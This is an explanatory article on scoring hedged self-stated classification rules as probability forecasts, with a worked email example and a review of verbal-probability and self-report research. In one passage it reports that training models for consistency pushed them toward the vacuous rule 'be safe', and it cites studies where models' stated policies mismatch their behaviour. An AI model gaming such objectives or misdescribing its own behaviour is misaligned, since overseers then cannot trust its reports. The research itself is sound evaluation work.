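# Scoring hedged classification rules as probability forecasts

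## Why a hedged rule needs a probability score

A classification rule describes how someone sorts items into classes, such as important and unimportant emails, or requests to answer and requests to refuse. People and language models can often state the rule they follow, and they often hedge it with a word like "usually", "mostly" or "rarely" to indicate how often it holds. To score such a rule as a probability forecast, an evaluator replaces each hedge with a probability, uses these probabilities to predict labels that were not used in stating the rule, and measures how far the predictions are from the actual labels.

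The respondent is the person or model that labels the items and states the rule. A stated rule consists of clauses, each linking a condition to a class, and the mapping is the table that gives every hedge its probability. Much of the recent work on self-stated rules uses language models as respondents, for a practical reason. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that developers can test a model in only a small fraction of the settings it may meet, so they may want to rely on the model's own account of what it would do in the rest. Whether they should rely on it at all is an empirical question, and the test works the same way for a person.

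### An illustrative inbox

Every section uses the same example, with illustrative figures. A respondent labels 200 emails, split randomly into two halves, as "important" or "not important". It labels the first 100, the training half, and then states its rule: "I usually mark an email important if it is from a colleague; otherwise I rarely do." Finally, it labels the other 100, the held-out items, which are not used to state the rule, choose the mapping or fit a statistical model for comparison.

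| Sender | Held-out emails | Marked important | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 40 | 32 | 0.80 |
| Anyone else | 60 | 6 | 0.10 |
| All | 100 | 38 | 0.38 |

The 0.38 in the bottom row is the base rate, the share of all items that receive the label. So someone with no rule could guess "not important" every time and be right for 62 of these 100 emails. In an inbox where the respondent marks only 2 emails in 100 as important, the same guess would be right 98 times, and a rule with 95% accuracy would do worse than guessing.

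The frequencies are the same in the training half. The provisional mapping is 0.70 for "usually" and 0.10 for "rarely". These are the values used in *CLUES* (2022), a benchmark for learning classifiers from explanations, and "Choosing a mapping" explains where they come from. With these values, the rule becomes a forecast of a 0.70 chance that the respondent marks any given email from a colleague and a 0.10 chance for any other email.

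Holding items back matters because a respondent can tailor a rule to labels it has already given. The rule "Colleagues, except the one about the parking permit" might fit the training half perfectly, but the exception would not help predict labels for new mail.

### Why counting violations fails

An evaluator can test an exact rule by counting the labels that break it. If the respondent had claimed to mark exactly the emails from colleagues as important, the 8 unmarked emails from colleagues and the 6 marked emails from other people would make 14 violations. But "usually" allows exceptions, so the evaluator has to decide how to treat them before counting violations. Here are two ways to treat them, applied to four rules the respondent might have stated about the same illustrative emails.

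| Stated rule | Violations, rounding each hedge to "always" or "never" | Violations, letting the hedge excuse exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Always if from a colleague; otherwise never | 14 | 14 |
| Usually if from a colleague; otherwise rarely | 14 | 0 |
| Slightly more often than not if from a colleague; otherwise slightly less often than not | 14 | 0 |
| Sometimes, whoever sends it | no obvious rounding | 0 |

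Under the first method, the respondent scores 14 whether it says "usually" or "always", so it gains nothing by honestly saying "usually", even though "always" is plainly false of its behaviour. Under the second method, every hedged rule gets a perfect score, so the respondent is safest stating the vaguest rule.

An evaluator could compromise by accepting "usually" whenever the label follows in more than half of the cases. The 32 out of 40 would pass, but so would 21 or 40 out of 40. If "usually" means 0.70 and the emails are independent, the chance that all 40 emails from colleagues get the mark is below one in a million, so 40 out of 40 would be strong evidence that the respondent chose the wrong word. The cut-off at one half also already attaches a number to the hedge, so the evaluator might as well use a number that distinguishes "usually" from "slightly more often than not".

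A probability score evaluates all four rules in the same way. Each rule gives a number between 0 and 1 for every email, every email counts toward the loss, and a confident mistake adds more loss than a tentative one. Both the Brier score (the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded 0 or 1) and the log score (the mean negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened) work this way; the arithmetic is in "Computing the Brier and log scores". "Sometimes, whoever sends it" becomes the same probability for every email, so it can at best match a forecast of the base rate. Someone has to convert the words into numbers, however, and readers may reasonably dispute those numbers.

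Some evaluators of self-stated rules nonetheless rely on counting. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four language models for their policies on 45 categories of harmful request, sorted each policy into a type such as absolute refusal or refusal with conditions, and checked the models' responses against it. Average agreement ranged from 0.25 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.80 for o4-mini. Mittal did not score policies "too vague or hedged" to yield a prediction. All 13 policies excluded this way came from o4-mini and were refusals to describe a policy, so no real hedge went unscored. But the exclusion made a large difference, because o4-mini's 0.80 drops to 0.57 when Mittal multiplies it by the share of categories with a usable policy. The prompt also demanded concrete, testable criteria, and Mittal concedes that this may have pushed the models into firmer commitments. If so,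 some of the violations occurred because the prompt led the models to leave out hedges they would otherwise have included.

### ArticulateRules and right-or-wrong grading

An older kind of test involves no hedges. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduces ArticulateRules, a dataset built from 29 templates for exact rules about short strings of words, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". In one task, a model gets labelled strings and labels a new one. In another, it gets labelled strings and states the rule in its own words, and a person or GPT-4 marks the statement right or wrong. Some strings are adversarial, for instance with the key word misspelled or in capitals, to check that the model's labels follow the rule and not something close to it.

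GPT-3 stated the rule correctly 7% of the time and GPT-4 72%. These averages cover only the three templates that each model classified best and leave out the other 26. The researchers also fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 until its labels followed ten of the rules more than 90% of the time, but it stated none of the ten correctly. After further training on correct explanations, it still scored zero on seven of them. Evidently a respondent can follow a simple rule reliably and be unable to state it. Most of this work dates from before mid-2023 and the models are outdated, so the design is now of more interest than the percentages.

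Right-or-wrong grading suits exact rules because any two different exact rules give different labels to at least one string, and a grader can find that string. Sherburn and colleagues accept even an unexpected rule if it describes the model's behaviour on a wide range of inputs. But suppose a model labels 80% of the strings containing "lizard" True, and its stated rule is that such strings are "mostly" True. No single string can show whether "mostly", "often" or "nearly always" is the right word. The grader would have to decide how far a word can be from the observed frequency before it counts as wrong, and any cutoff would give opposite grades to some nearly identical statements.

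ArticulateRules already has a mild form of this problem. GPT-4 labelled about 93% of the adversarial strings correctly on its best three templates, so even there the exact rule only approximately described its behaviour, and the researchers had to choose a tolerance of around 90%. That tolerance is a minor detail when the rule is exact, but it becomes the main point in dispute when the rule is hedged.

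Another option is to ignore the hedge. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) includes a grading prompt under which "I will", "I tend to" and "I sometimes" all count as predictions of behaviour. That seems fine for checking whether a model mentions a hidden habit at all, but it discards the information about how often the habit occurs.

### The respondent's own labels and the correct labels

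A stated rule can fail by misdescribing how the respondent labels, or by accurately describing the labeling of a respondent who has the category wrong.

An experiment on GPT-4 shows that a model can label objects consistently with its stated rule even when that rule is wrong. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, showed the model sets of objects of various sizes, colours and shapes, with labels that followed a hidden rule, and asked it to state the rule and label the next set. For 34 hidden rules that needed only simple logical connectives such as "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4's labels agreed with its own stated rule for 96.3% of objects, but its final stated rule was equivalent to the hidden one in only 44.1% of cases. On harder rules, which involved comparisons between objects in a set, agreement with its own rule was still 95.5% in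 the sample they checked, and it never recovered the hidden rule.

GPT-4 seems to describe its own labeling very well when its rules are scored against its own labels, but it seems to have learned the task only moderately well when they are scored against the correct labels. In the inbox example, the correct labels might be those of a manager who has decided which emails matter. From here on, the outcome to predict is the respondent's own label unless the text says otherwise.

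### Stating the rule before or after labelling

The 96.3% is good evidence that GPT-4 can follow a rule of its own, but much weaker evidence that the rule describes how it would have sorted the objects if it hadn't written one. GPT-4 wrote the rule first and the labels straight afterwards, in the same reply, so it could simply apply the rule. Asking for a rule may also have changed the sorting, since accuracy on the last quarter of the objects was 0.987 without the request and 0.934 with it.

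In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) had 173 people do two tasks in different orders. Participants named the colour of objects in line drawings partly filled with colour, and they used a slider to set the minimum percentage of an object's pixels that must be coloured for the colour word to apply. Those who set the slider before seeing any drawings chose 60% on average, while those who set it at the end chose 52%. When naming colours, the first group actually switched to the colour word at about 33% coverage and the second at about 26%. Nemitz and colleagues take the parallel shift as a sign that stating a rule influences later behaviour.

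Stating the rule first may influence the labels, and stating it last may just summarise labels the respondent remembers giving. In the illustrative inbox, the respondent states its rule between the two halves, and the matching frequencies give no sign that this changed its labelling. With a language model, the evaluator can also ask for the rule and the labels in separate conversations, as Mittal did, which isn't possible with people.

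The colour study also has a bearing on counting. For drawings with about half their pixels coloured, people's labels matched their stated threshold only about 30% of the time. Against a threshold inferred from their labels, the match stayed above 80%. It looks as though people applied a fairly steady rule and got its number wrong, which fits a known tendency to overestimate coloured areas. A tally of violations lumps that together with labelling at random. (If the same labels supply the threshold and then test it, part of the improvement comes free, which is one more reason to hold items out.)

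### What later work has found about self-stated rules

Results for language models are mixed. The vision-language models in the colour study did worse than the human participants. GPT-5-mini's answers contradicted its stated threshold in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a strong typical colour, such as apples, although it could estimate the coloured share accurately when asked.

The most favourable evidence concerns explanations of single answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer on a similar case, with and without the explanation. The predictors made 11–37% fewer errors with the explanation, though 5–15% of explanations led all five to the wrong answer.

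Blandfort and Pawar got a much worse result. They had models predict rates of their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pushback. Given only a description of the situation, the models' predictions correlated with the measured rates at +0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to +0.24, and asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave +0.28.

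These findings conflict less than they appear to. Mayne and colleagues tested each explanation on cases that differed from the original in at most two features, while Blandfort and Pawar asked for a rate over a kind of situation. A stated rule also covers a class of items, so Blandfort and Pawar's result is probably the better guide to what an evaluator should expect.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, tested rules more directly. They asked a language model to state its rule for handling various categories of request, then had a second model predict its refusals with and without that rule. Before the model was trained for this, the rule made the predictions slightly worse (−0.09, on a scale where 1 means the rule removes every prediction error). Training the model to state rules that fit its behaviour raised the figure to 0.81. Without safeguards, however, training for consistency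 often pushed models towards the rule "be safe", which fits nearly any behaviour and so doesn't help predict it.

A short literature search, far from exhaustive, turned up no published study that runs the whole procedure on self-stated rules, from hedge to number to score on held-out labels. The parts come from several literatures:

- Work on verbal probability, such as *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), asks what number a respondent attaches to a word.
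- Work on linguistic calibration builds lexicons of hedging expressions with confidence scores, as *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) does.
- Research on learning from language supplies ready-made mappings like the one in *CLUES*. It also supplies an alternative in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), which gives each worded rule its own error rates and takes no numbers from the hedges.
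- Forecasting research contributes the scores; *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), for example, uses the Brier score to tell good human forecasters from bad ones.

A second experiment by Pres and colleagues comes closest to the full procedure. A model simulates flips of a biased coin and separately states the coin's probability of heads. The researchers score that stated probability by the log-likelihood it gives to the model's own flips. Because the model states a number, they don't have to convert a word like "usually" into a probability.

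## Rewriting the stated rule as conditional probabilities

To score a stated rule, the evaluator first turns each clause into a conditional probability. For example, P(important | colleague) is the chance that the respondent marks an email important given that a colleague sent it. This takes a minute or two for the rule in the illustrative inbox. Many rules are harder to convert because people swap the condition and the outcome, leave cases out, contradict themselves or forget to hedge.

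### The coding steps

A coder follows the same steps for every stated rule:

1. Split the rule into clauses, each with one condition and one class. "Otherwise" and "unless" each start a new clause.
2. For each clause, record the condition, the class, the hedge (or its absence) and the direction. The direction is "condition to class" if the hedge tells how often items that meet the condition get the class, and "class to condition" if it tells how often items in the class meet the condition.
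3. Go through the held-out items and note which clause covers each one. Some items may fall under no clause and others under two.
4. Give every held-out item one probability of receiving the label, using the mapping and whatever conventions the evaluator has fixed for the awkward cases.

The first two rows below are the example rule. The other two are clauses that the respondent might have added.

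| Words | Condition | Class | Hedge | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I usually mark an email important if it is from a colleague" | A colleague sent it | Important | usually | Condition to class |
| "otherwise I rarely do" | Someone else sent it | Important | rarely | Condition to class |
| "Important emails usually carry a deadline" | It carries a deadline | Important | usually | Class to condition |
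| "Emails from my boss are important" | The boss sent it | Important | none | Condition to class |

The coder should stay close to the respondent's wording. If the respondent says that emails from colleagues are "rarely unimportant", the class is "not important" and the mapping assigns "rarely" a probability of 0.10, so the probability of "important" is 0.90. "Usually important" would have given 0.70. The mapping produces this gap, which may look odd, but a coder who rephrases the clause to close it changes the probability.

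"And" and "or" need the same care. In *Zero-Shot Classification by Logical Reasoning on Natural Language Explanations*, Han, Pei and colleagues (2022) built a classifier that parses each explanation of a category into conditions joined by "and" or "or". It chose the right class 57.4% of the time on real-world tasks from the *CLUES* benchmark. A version that ignored this structure and added up the conditions was right 45.8% of the time.

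### Blind coding and agreement

Coders should not see the respondent's labels. Someone who knows that the respondent marked only 6 of the 60 emails from other people can easily drift towards whichever reading of the rule predicts a low number. Coders need the emails themselves to decide whether a contractor counts as a colleague, but the evaluator can remove the labels first. If a condition is too vague to check ("if it feels urgent"), the coder records that and treats the clause as covering no emails.

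Having two coders work independently will show how much of the result depends on one person's reading. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generics in science communication* when they sorted free-text survey answers. Two researchers applied a classification scheme fixed in advance, reported their agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and then settled their differences by discussion.

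Kappa is worth reporting next to the raw percentage of agreement because most clauses run from condition to class, so two careless coders would often agree by default. Suppose two coders each mark 80 of 100 clauses as running from condition to class, and they agree on 90 of the 100. They would agree on 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. The evaluator should report agreement on the clauses separately from agreement on which items they cover, since two people can read a clause identically and still disagree about whether it covers the contractor.

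### The direction of a clause

"Emails from colleagues are usually important" gives P(important | colleague) = 0.70, which is already a forecast. "Important emails usually carry a deadline" gives P(deadline | important) = 0.70, but the evaluator needs the reverse, P(important | deadline). *Zero-shot Learning of Classifiers from Natural Language Quantification* (Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell, 2018) describes a parser for such statements that separates the same two directions of conditioning.

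Bayes' rule does the inversion:

P(important | deadline) = P(deadline | important) × P(important) / P(deadline)

The evaluator takes the base rate, P(important) = 0.38, from the training half. P(deadline) comes from counting the emails that contain a deadline, which requires no labels.

Among 100 emails, 38 are important and 70% of those, or 26.6 on average, carry a deadline. If 30 of the 100 emails carry deadlines, the probability that an email with a deadline is important is 26.6 / 30 = 0.89. If 50 carry deadlines, it is 26.6 / 50 = 0.53. A coder who read the 70% as the share of emails with deadlines that are important would forecast 0.70 in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

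By the same figures, an average of 11.4 important emails have no deadline, so the forecast for an email without one is 11.4 / 70 = 0.16 in the first inbox and 11.4 / 50 = 0.23 in the second. An inverted clause therefore gives a forecast for every email.

The inversion sometimes gives a probability above 1, which is impossible. If only 20 emails in 100 carried deadlines, for example, the formula would give 1.33. At most 20 of the 38 important emails, or 53%, could then carry a deadline, so either the respondent is wrong about how often its important emails carry deadlines or 0.70 is too high a value for what it means by "usually". The evaluator should record this conflict before capping the forecast at some value below 1.

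Inversion also uses two facts the respondent never stated, the base rate and the share of emails with deadlines. That seems acceptable as long as the benchmarks use the same facts. If the respondent is still available, it is simpler to ask "And how often do you mark an email important if it has a deadline?" before the second round of labelling.

A clause can also have no condition, as in "I rarely mark anything important". The mapping turns this into P(important) = 0.10, the respondent's own estimate of its base rate.

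### Silent cases

Suppose the respondent had stopped after the first clause, "I usually mark an email important if it is from a colleague." The 60 emails from other people would then be silent cases, meaning items that no clause covers. They still need a forecast, because dropping them would let a respondent improve its score by describing only the easy cases. There are three obvious candidates for that forecast.

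| Forecast for the 60 other emails | Where it comes from | Average forecast over all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | The base rate | 0.51 |
| 0.30 | The mirror image of the clause (1 − 0.70) | 0.46 |
| 0.17 | The value that makes the average equal the base rate | 0.38 |

Using the base rate assumes that the evaluator knows nothing about these emails beyond what is true of emails in general, so the respondent gets no credit for cases it never mentioned. Strictly speaking, it is also inconsistent, because if 70% of emails from colleagues are important and only 38% of all emails are, then fewer than 38% of the rest must be. Using 38% for the rest therefore raises the average forecast to 0.51, above the base rate.

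The mirror image assumes that the respondent marks colleagues' emails exactly as often as they leave other people's unmarked. The respondent didn't state this second clause, and the rule is also compatible with marking 70% of everybody's emails, or all the emails from customers. Listeners do often infer such a clause from "if". For example, a child who hears "if you tidy your room, you can have ice cream" will expect none for an untidy room.

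The 0.17 follows from the clause and the base rate. If x is the forecast for the other emails, then 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × x = 0.38, and x = 0.10 / 0.60. This calculation adds the base rate to the rule, as the first treatment also does, but adds no new claim about how the respondent treats other senders. Its weakness is that it assumes 0.70 is the right probability for "usually". With 0.80, x would be 0.10. With 0.95, x would be zero, and the log score would be infinite if the respondent marked even one of these emails.

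The base rate is probably the best choice for a headline figure, because the score then can't be credited to the evaluator's algebra. The 0.17 is better for measuring how much the clause would help a reader who already knows the base rate. The mirror image is hard to defend unless the respondent, when asked, confirms that it meant "only if". The evaluator has to choose before anyone looks at the held-out labels, and the report should state how many items were silent. "Computing the Brier and log scores" shows how much the three treatments change the result.

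If the respondent has also stated a base rate ("I rarely mark anything important"), the evaluator could convert it to a probability, such as 0.10, and use that for cases the rule doesn't cover. The forecast would then be based entirely on the respondent's statements, though in this inbox 0.10 would be far below the measured rate of 0.38.

### Overlapping clauses and exceptions

Suppose the respondent says it usually marks emails from colleagues important and rarely marks newsletters important. If a colleague sends a newsletter, the first clause gives a 0.70 probability that the respondent marks it important, and the second gives 0.10.

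Averaging gives 0.40. The method is easy to explain and its result always stays between the two numbers, but it has no real justification as a way to combine evidence. Suppose a third clause described a condition that makes no difference, so its probability was the base rate of 0.38. Averaging that with the 0.70 for "usually" would lower the forecast to 0.54, even though the respondent gave no reason to lower it.

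The alternative is to add log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. The evaluator starts from the log-odds of the base rate and adds the amount by which each clause departs from them:

| | Probability | Log-odds | Departure from the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.38 | −0.49 | |
| "usually" | 0.70 | 0.85 | +1.34 |
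| "rarely" | 0.10 | −2.20 | −1.71 |
| Combined | 0.30 | −0.86 | −0.37 |

The result is about 0.30, which is below the average because "rarely" is further from the base rate on this scale than "usually" is. A clause at the base rate now adds zero, as it should.

This method assumes that the two conditions are independent within each class. Among the emails that the respondent marks important, those from colleagues must be as likely to be newsletters as the rest, and the same must hold among the emails it leaves unmarked. Stated rules often break this assumption because people repeat themselves. If the respondent usually marks emails from colleagues and usually marks emails from the company's own address, adding log-odds gives 0.90 for an email that meets both conditions. But the two conditions may describe the same emails, in which case the right answer is still 0.70. The evaluator can check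 for this without labels by counting how often the conditions occur together. If they almost always do, averaging is safer.

Little published guidance exists on this choice. Han and colleagues take the highest score among the explanations given for a category, which works when every explanation supports the category. Here it would give the colleague's newsletter 0.70 and ignore the newsletter clause. Srivastava and colleagues train a classifier whose predictions on unlabelled items match all the statements on average, with some slack for contradictory advice. Their method can handle conflicting statements, but the forecast for any one email depends on a trained model as well as on the respondent's words.

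Often the respondent has already indicated which clause takes precedence. "I usually mark an email important if it is from a colleague, unless it is a newsletter" contains an exception, which the coder writes as another clause with the condition "a newsletter from a colleague", the class "not important" and no hedge. This clause replaces the general one for the emails it covers. If 10 of the 40 emails from colleagues are newsletters, those 10 get the exception's probability and the other 30 keep their 0.70. Combining the two probabilities would ignore the word "unless". The evaluator likewise uses the narrower clause whenever one condition contains another, as "a colleague" contains "my boss", and combines probabilities only when neither condition contains the other.

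### Clauses without a hedge

"Emails from my boss are important" contains no word for the mapping to convert. Such clauses are common. Only about a third of the statements in the email descriptions that Srivastava and colleagues used contained a quantifier, their term for words like "usually" and "all". They ignored unhedged statements when training their classifier. An evaluator who does the same would score emails from the boss using the colleague clause at 0.70, or treat them as silent cases if there is no such clause. Leaving out unhedged clauses is simple, but it can discard most of what a respondent said, including the parts the respondent was surest of.

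Reading the clause as "always", which Srivastava and colleagues give a probability of 0.95, goes to the other extreme. Linguists would class the sentence as a generic, a generalisation about a kind that doesn't specify how many members it holds for. Generics tolerate exceptions. For example, "Robins lay eggs" sounds true although only the females do.

No fixed percentage seems to separate true generics from false ones. "Robins are female" sounds false, though it holds for the same half of all robins. Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, propose that a generic means only that the share of members with the property exceeds some threshold, and that listeners work out the threshold from context. An evaluator can derive a number from their model by assuming that every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely and that, before hearing the sentence, the listener considered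 every share equally likely too. A share of 0.9 then exceeds 90% of the possible thresholds and a share of 0.3 exceeds 30%, so after hearing the sentence the listener should weight each share in proportion to its size. The average of that distribution is two-thirds, slightly below the provisional 0.70 for "usually".

Actual listeners infer much higher percentages. In an earlier experiment, people read sentences such as "Lorches have purple feathers" about invented animals and estimated that about 95% of the animals had the property. Other participants, who learned the percentage first, accepted the same sentences at an average of about 70%, and sometimes at far lower percentages. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) set out to replicate the experiment in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* and found the same gap.

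Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal, in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, object to how such experiments measure acceptance. Averaging every percentage at which someone accepts a sentence gives a figure well above the lowest one they would accept. The researchers instead asked participants directly for the minimum, and compared generics with hedged sentences. Percentages for "most", "usually" and "typically" were about equal, and those for generics were clearly higher, both when people inferred a percentage and when they set the minimum. This is the most useful result of the group here because it compares a missing hedge with "usually" on one scale. It suggests that an unhedged clause should get a probability above 0.70.

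It is unclear how much more. People presumably expect either nearly all members of a species or nearly none to have a given feather colour, and this raises their estimates. A person's email habits are less uniform. But Cella and colleagues got similar estimates for generics about groups of people, whom participants expected to vary more than animals.

A respondent may also leave out the hedge for reasons unrelated to frequency:

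- It may only be drawing a contrast. *Generics and Alternatives* measures how assertable a generic is by the property's frequency in the group minus its frequency in the alternatives. On that account, a respondent that marks 40% of its boss's emails and 2% of everyone else's has some reason to call the boss's emails important.
- The stakes may be high. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, found that the danger of a property influences whether people assert a generic about it, though perhaps less than earlier work suggested.

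Grammar may matter as well. *General aptitude and the assumption of truth in deductively rational reasoning* describes a small test in which 38 of 44 psychology students judged the sentence "If it is a bird, then it can fly" false after a reminder about ostriches and penguins. So "If it's from my boss, it's important" may be a stricter claim than "Emails from my boss are important". However, the reminder strongly encouraged that answer, and the students didn't judge the generic version. Even an explicit "all" can allow exceptions. *Do all ducks lay eggs?* reports that adults often accepted "all ducks lay eggs" while knowing that only one sex does.

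The most defensible treatment is to give unhedged rules their own probability in the mapping, above that for "usually" and no higher than that for "always", and to vary it later along with the other numbers. For the boss's emails, that means a probability between 0.70 and 0.95. The coder then only has to record that the hedge is missing. This matters most when the coder is a language model. Peters and colleagues had people and models rate how widely unhedged scientific claims apply, on a five-point scale. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher than laypeople's and DeepSeek-V3.1's were 0.53 points higher, while psychologists' were 0.32 points lower. If similar differences hold for rules about email, a model that supplied the number itself would tend to assign a higher probability to "Emails from my boss are important" than a human coder would.

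## What numbers people and language models attach to hedges

Psychologists have been asking people for over half a century what percentage they take a word like "likely" to mean. In most of these experiments, a participant reads a word and gives a number, as an evaluator must with "usually". The respondent does the reverse, picking a word for its own habit, which it may be able to estimate only roughly. In the illustrative inbox, the evaluator reads "usually" as 0.70, while the respondent uses it for emails that it marks 80% of the time. Both may be using the word normally, because the numbers people attach to it differ by more than that. Evidence about how people read hedges therefore can't replace evidence about how they produce them, and most of the existing evidence is about reading.

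### Probability words, frequency adverbs and quantifiers

A respondent can hedge the same clause in three ways:

- "Emails from colleagues are likely to be important" uses a probability word.
- "I usually mark emails from colleagues important" uses a frequency adverb.
- "I mark most emails from colleagues important" uses a quantifier.

"Usually" and "most" both describe the share of these emails that gets the mark, so they translate directly into a forecast. "Likely" may instead describe the respondent's uncertainty about each email. Suppose the respondent gives every email from a colleague a 70% chance of being important, and marks any email that is probably important. "Likely to be important" would accurately describe its uncertainty, but a 70% forecast would badly predict its labels, because it would mark all of the emails. If the respondent is still available, a coder should ask which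 meaning it intended when it used a probability word.

Rules mostly use frequency adverbs and quantifiers, but researchers mostly study probability words. Some experiments use sentences that only probability words fit. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly et al., 2024) used sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", where "usually" can't replace "likely". *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu et al., 2026) combined several earlier studies into a table of 115 expressions with the average number people gave for each. Only about five describe how often something happens: "usually", "seldom", "rare", "slightly more than half the time" and "slightly less than half the time".

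Numbers may carry over from one family to another. In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (1990), Mosteller and Youtz found that expressions built on "often" and "frequent" had roughly the same averages as those built on "likely" and "probable". In the experiments by Reuter and colleagues described above, percentages for "most" and "usually" were about equal. Strictly speaking, "most" is true of 51 emails in 100, but if it is close to "usually", people generally take it to mean a good deal more.

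### Average readings

Mosteller and Youtz collected the averages from 20 studies of 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers, and the studies differed in their instructions, question formats and contexts. Even so, the averages for most expressions varied only modestly from study to study. Mosteller and Youtz concluded that it might be practical to give such words standard numbers. "Possible" was the exception because it had distinctly different meanings for different people.

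The table below combines some of their values with those from Duan and colleagues and from an online experiment in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019). The last column shows the responses 809 members of the public gave when they saw each phrase on its own.

| Word | Mosteller and Youtz | Duan and colleagues | Wintle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | 0.98 | | |
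| certain | 0.95 | 0.96 | |
| usually | | 0.77 | |
| likely | | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| possible | | 0.46 | |
| unlikely | | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| seldom | | 0.16 | |
| rare | | 0.07 | |
| never | 0.01 | | |

The 0.77 for "usually" is the most relevant number here and one of the least well supported. It rests on 187 ratings, compared with 2,227 for "likely". Counts of 185 to 188 recur in Duan and colleagues' table, which suggests that these entries come from a single survey, probably the one that Lichtenstein and Newman published in 1967. *Quantifying the qualities of language* describes what seems to be the same survey. The participants were all male employees of the System Development Corporation, and many of them declined to rate certain words as too ambiguous, so the averages leave out some of the people who were least sure what the words meant. The survey is also almost 60 years old, while the studies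 Mosteller and Youtz review found that meanings stayed stable over 20 years.

"Mostly", "often", "sometimes" and "rarely" are missing from the table. "Often" presumably belongs near "likely" and "mostly" near "usually". "Rarely" should be near "rare" and "seldom", and the provisional 0.10 lies between those two. "Sometimes" is the hardest to place. Taken literally, it only rules out "never", much as "possible" only rules out "impossible". According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, people split over "possible", with some answering near zero and others near 50%. "Sometimes" may well divide people the same way, and its average would then describe hardly anyone's answer.

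Mosteller and Youtz offer the rule that adding "very" or a negation gives a meaning half as far from the appropriate end of the scale as the original. "Likely" is at 0.655, which is 0.345 below 1, so "very likely" should be about 0.17 below 1, at 0.83. The table by Duan and colleagues has 0.85. If the rule for negation is that "unlikely" is half as far above 0 as "likely" is below 1, "unlikely" should be at 0.17, and the table has 0.20. Halving that 0.20 gives 0.10 for "very unlikely", and the table has 0.12. The check isn't fully independent, because both compilations probably include some of the same early studies, but the rule seems good enough to fill gaps. For example, if "rarely" is 0.10, "very rarely" would be 0.05.

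### How much individual readers differ

People can differ widely in the probability they attach to a hedge, even when the average hardly changes from one study to the next. Wintle and colleagues gave 924 participants eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as one saying that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate, and asked what probability the writers had in mind. The average was 73% for "likely", with a standard deviation of 13 points, and 29% for "unlikely", with a standard deviation of 21. If the answers were roughly bell-shaped, about two-thirds of participants would put "likely" between 60% and 86%, and "unlikely" between 8% and 50%.

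Belem and colleagues instead measured how often people gave the same answer. They showed 94 people sentences that used 14 expressions of uncertainty to describe what a speaker believed, and asked for the speaker's probability in steps of 5 points. The most common answer for each expression matched only 27.6% of the answers on average, and one participant's answer matched another's 17.6% of the time.

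Individual people also use one word for a wide range of probabilities. Dhami and Mandel's *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* reviews experiments in which participants rate how well each probability from 0 to 1 fits a given word. For some physicians, "possible" covered a range of 63 percentage points. The review also reports that people typically have no more than ten probability terms in their vocabulary. A respondent with so few words can't have one for 0.75 and another for 0.80, so part of the imprecision remains even if the evaluator knows exactly how the respondent uses each word.

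Published averages are therefore more useful for scoring many respondents than for scoring one. Across a hundred respondents, some will use "usually" for more than 0.77 and others for less, and the errors will partly cancel. With one respondent, the evaluator could easily be off by 10 or 15 percentage points, and a larger survey of other people wouldn't fix that.

Asking the respondent for a number would help. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, some participants saw the official range in brackets beside each word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". The ranges they gave overlapped with the official ones by 66% on average, compared with 32% for participants who saw only the words. A separate table of definitions helped much less (39%), and fewer than half of the participants who could open one did so. But people tend not to volunteer numbers. Dhami and Mandel describe a "preference paradox",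 in which most people prefer to express uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers, so the respondent will probably prefer to give words while the evaluator prefers to get numbers.

### Negative words and opposites

Readers disagree more about negative words than positive ones, as the standard deviations for "likely" and "unlikely" show. Wintle and colleagues suggest that people get less practice with unlikely events, because they notice what happens more than what doesn't. They also mention that positive phrases may focus a reader on reasons why something would happen, while negative ones point only vaguely to its not happening.

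People generally place negative expressions further from 50% than the corresponding positive ones. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, by Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, found this pattern except in expressions using the word "chance". The old survey of company employees found it too, with 0.79 for "quite likely" and 0.11 for "quite unlikely", where symmetry would have given 0.21. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* reports means of 67.2% for "likely" and 20.8% for "unlikely", and 65.3% for "probable" and 14.1% for "improbable".

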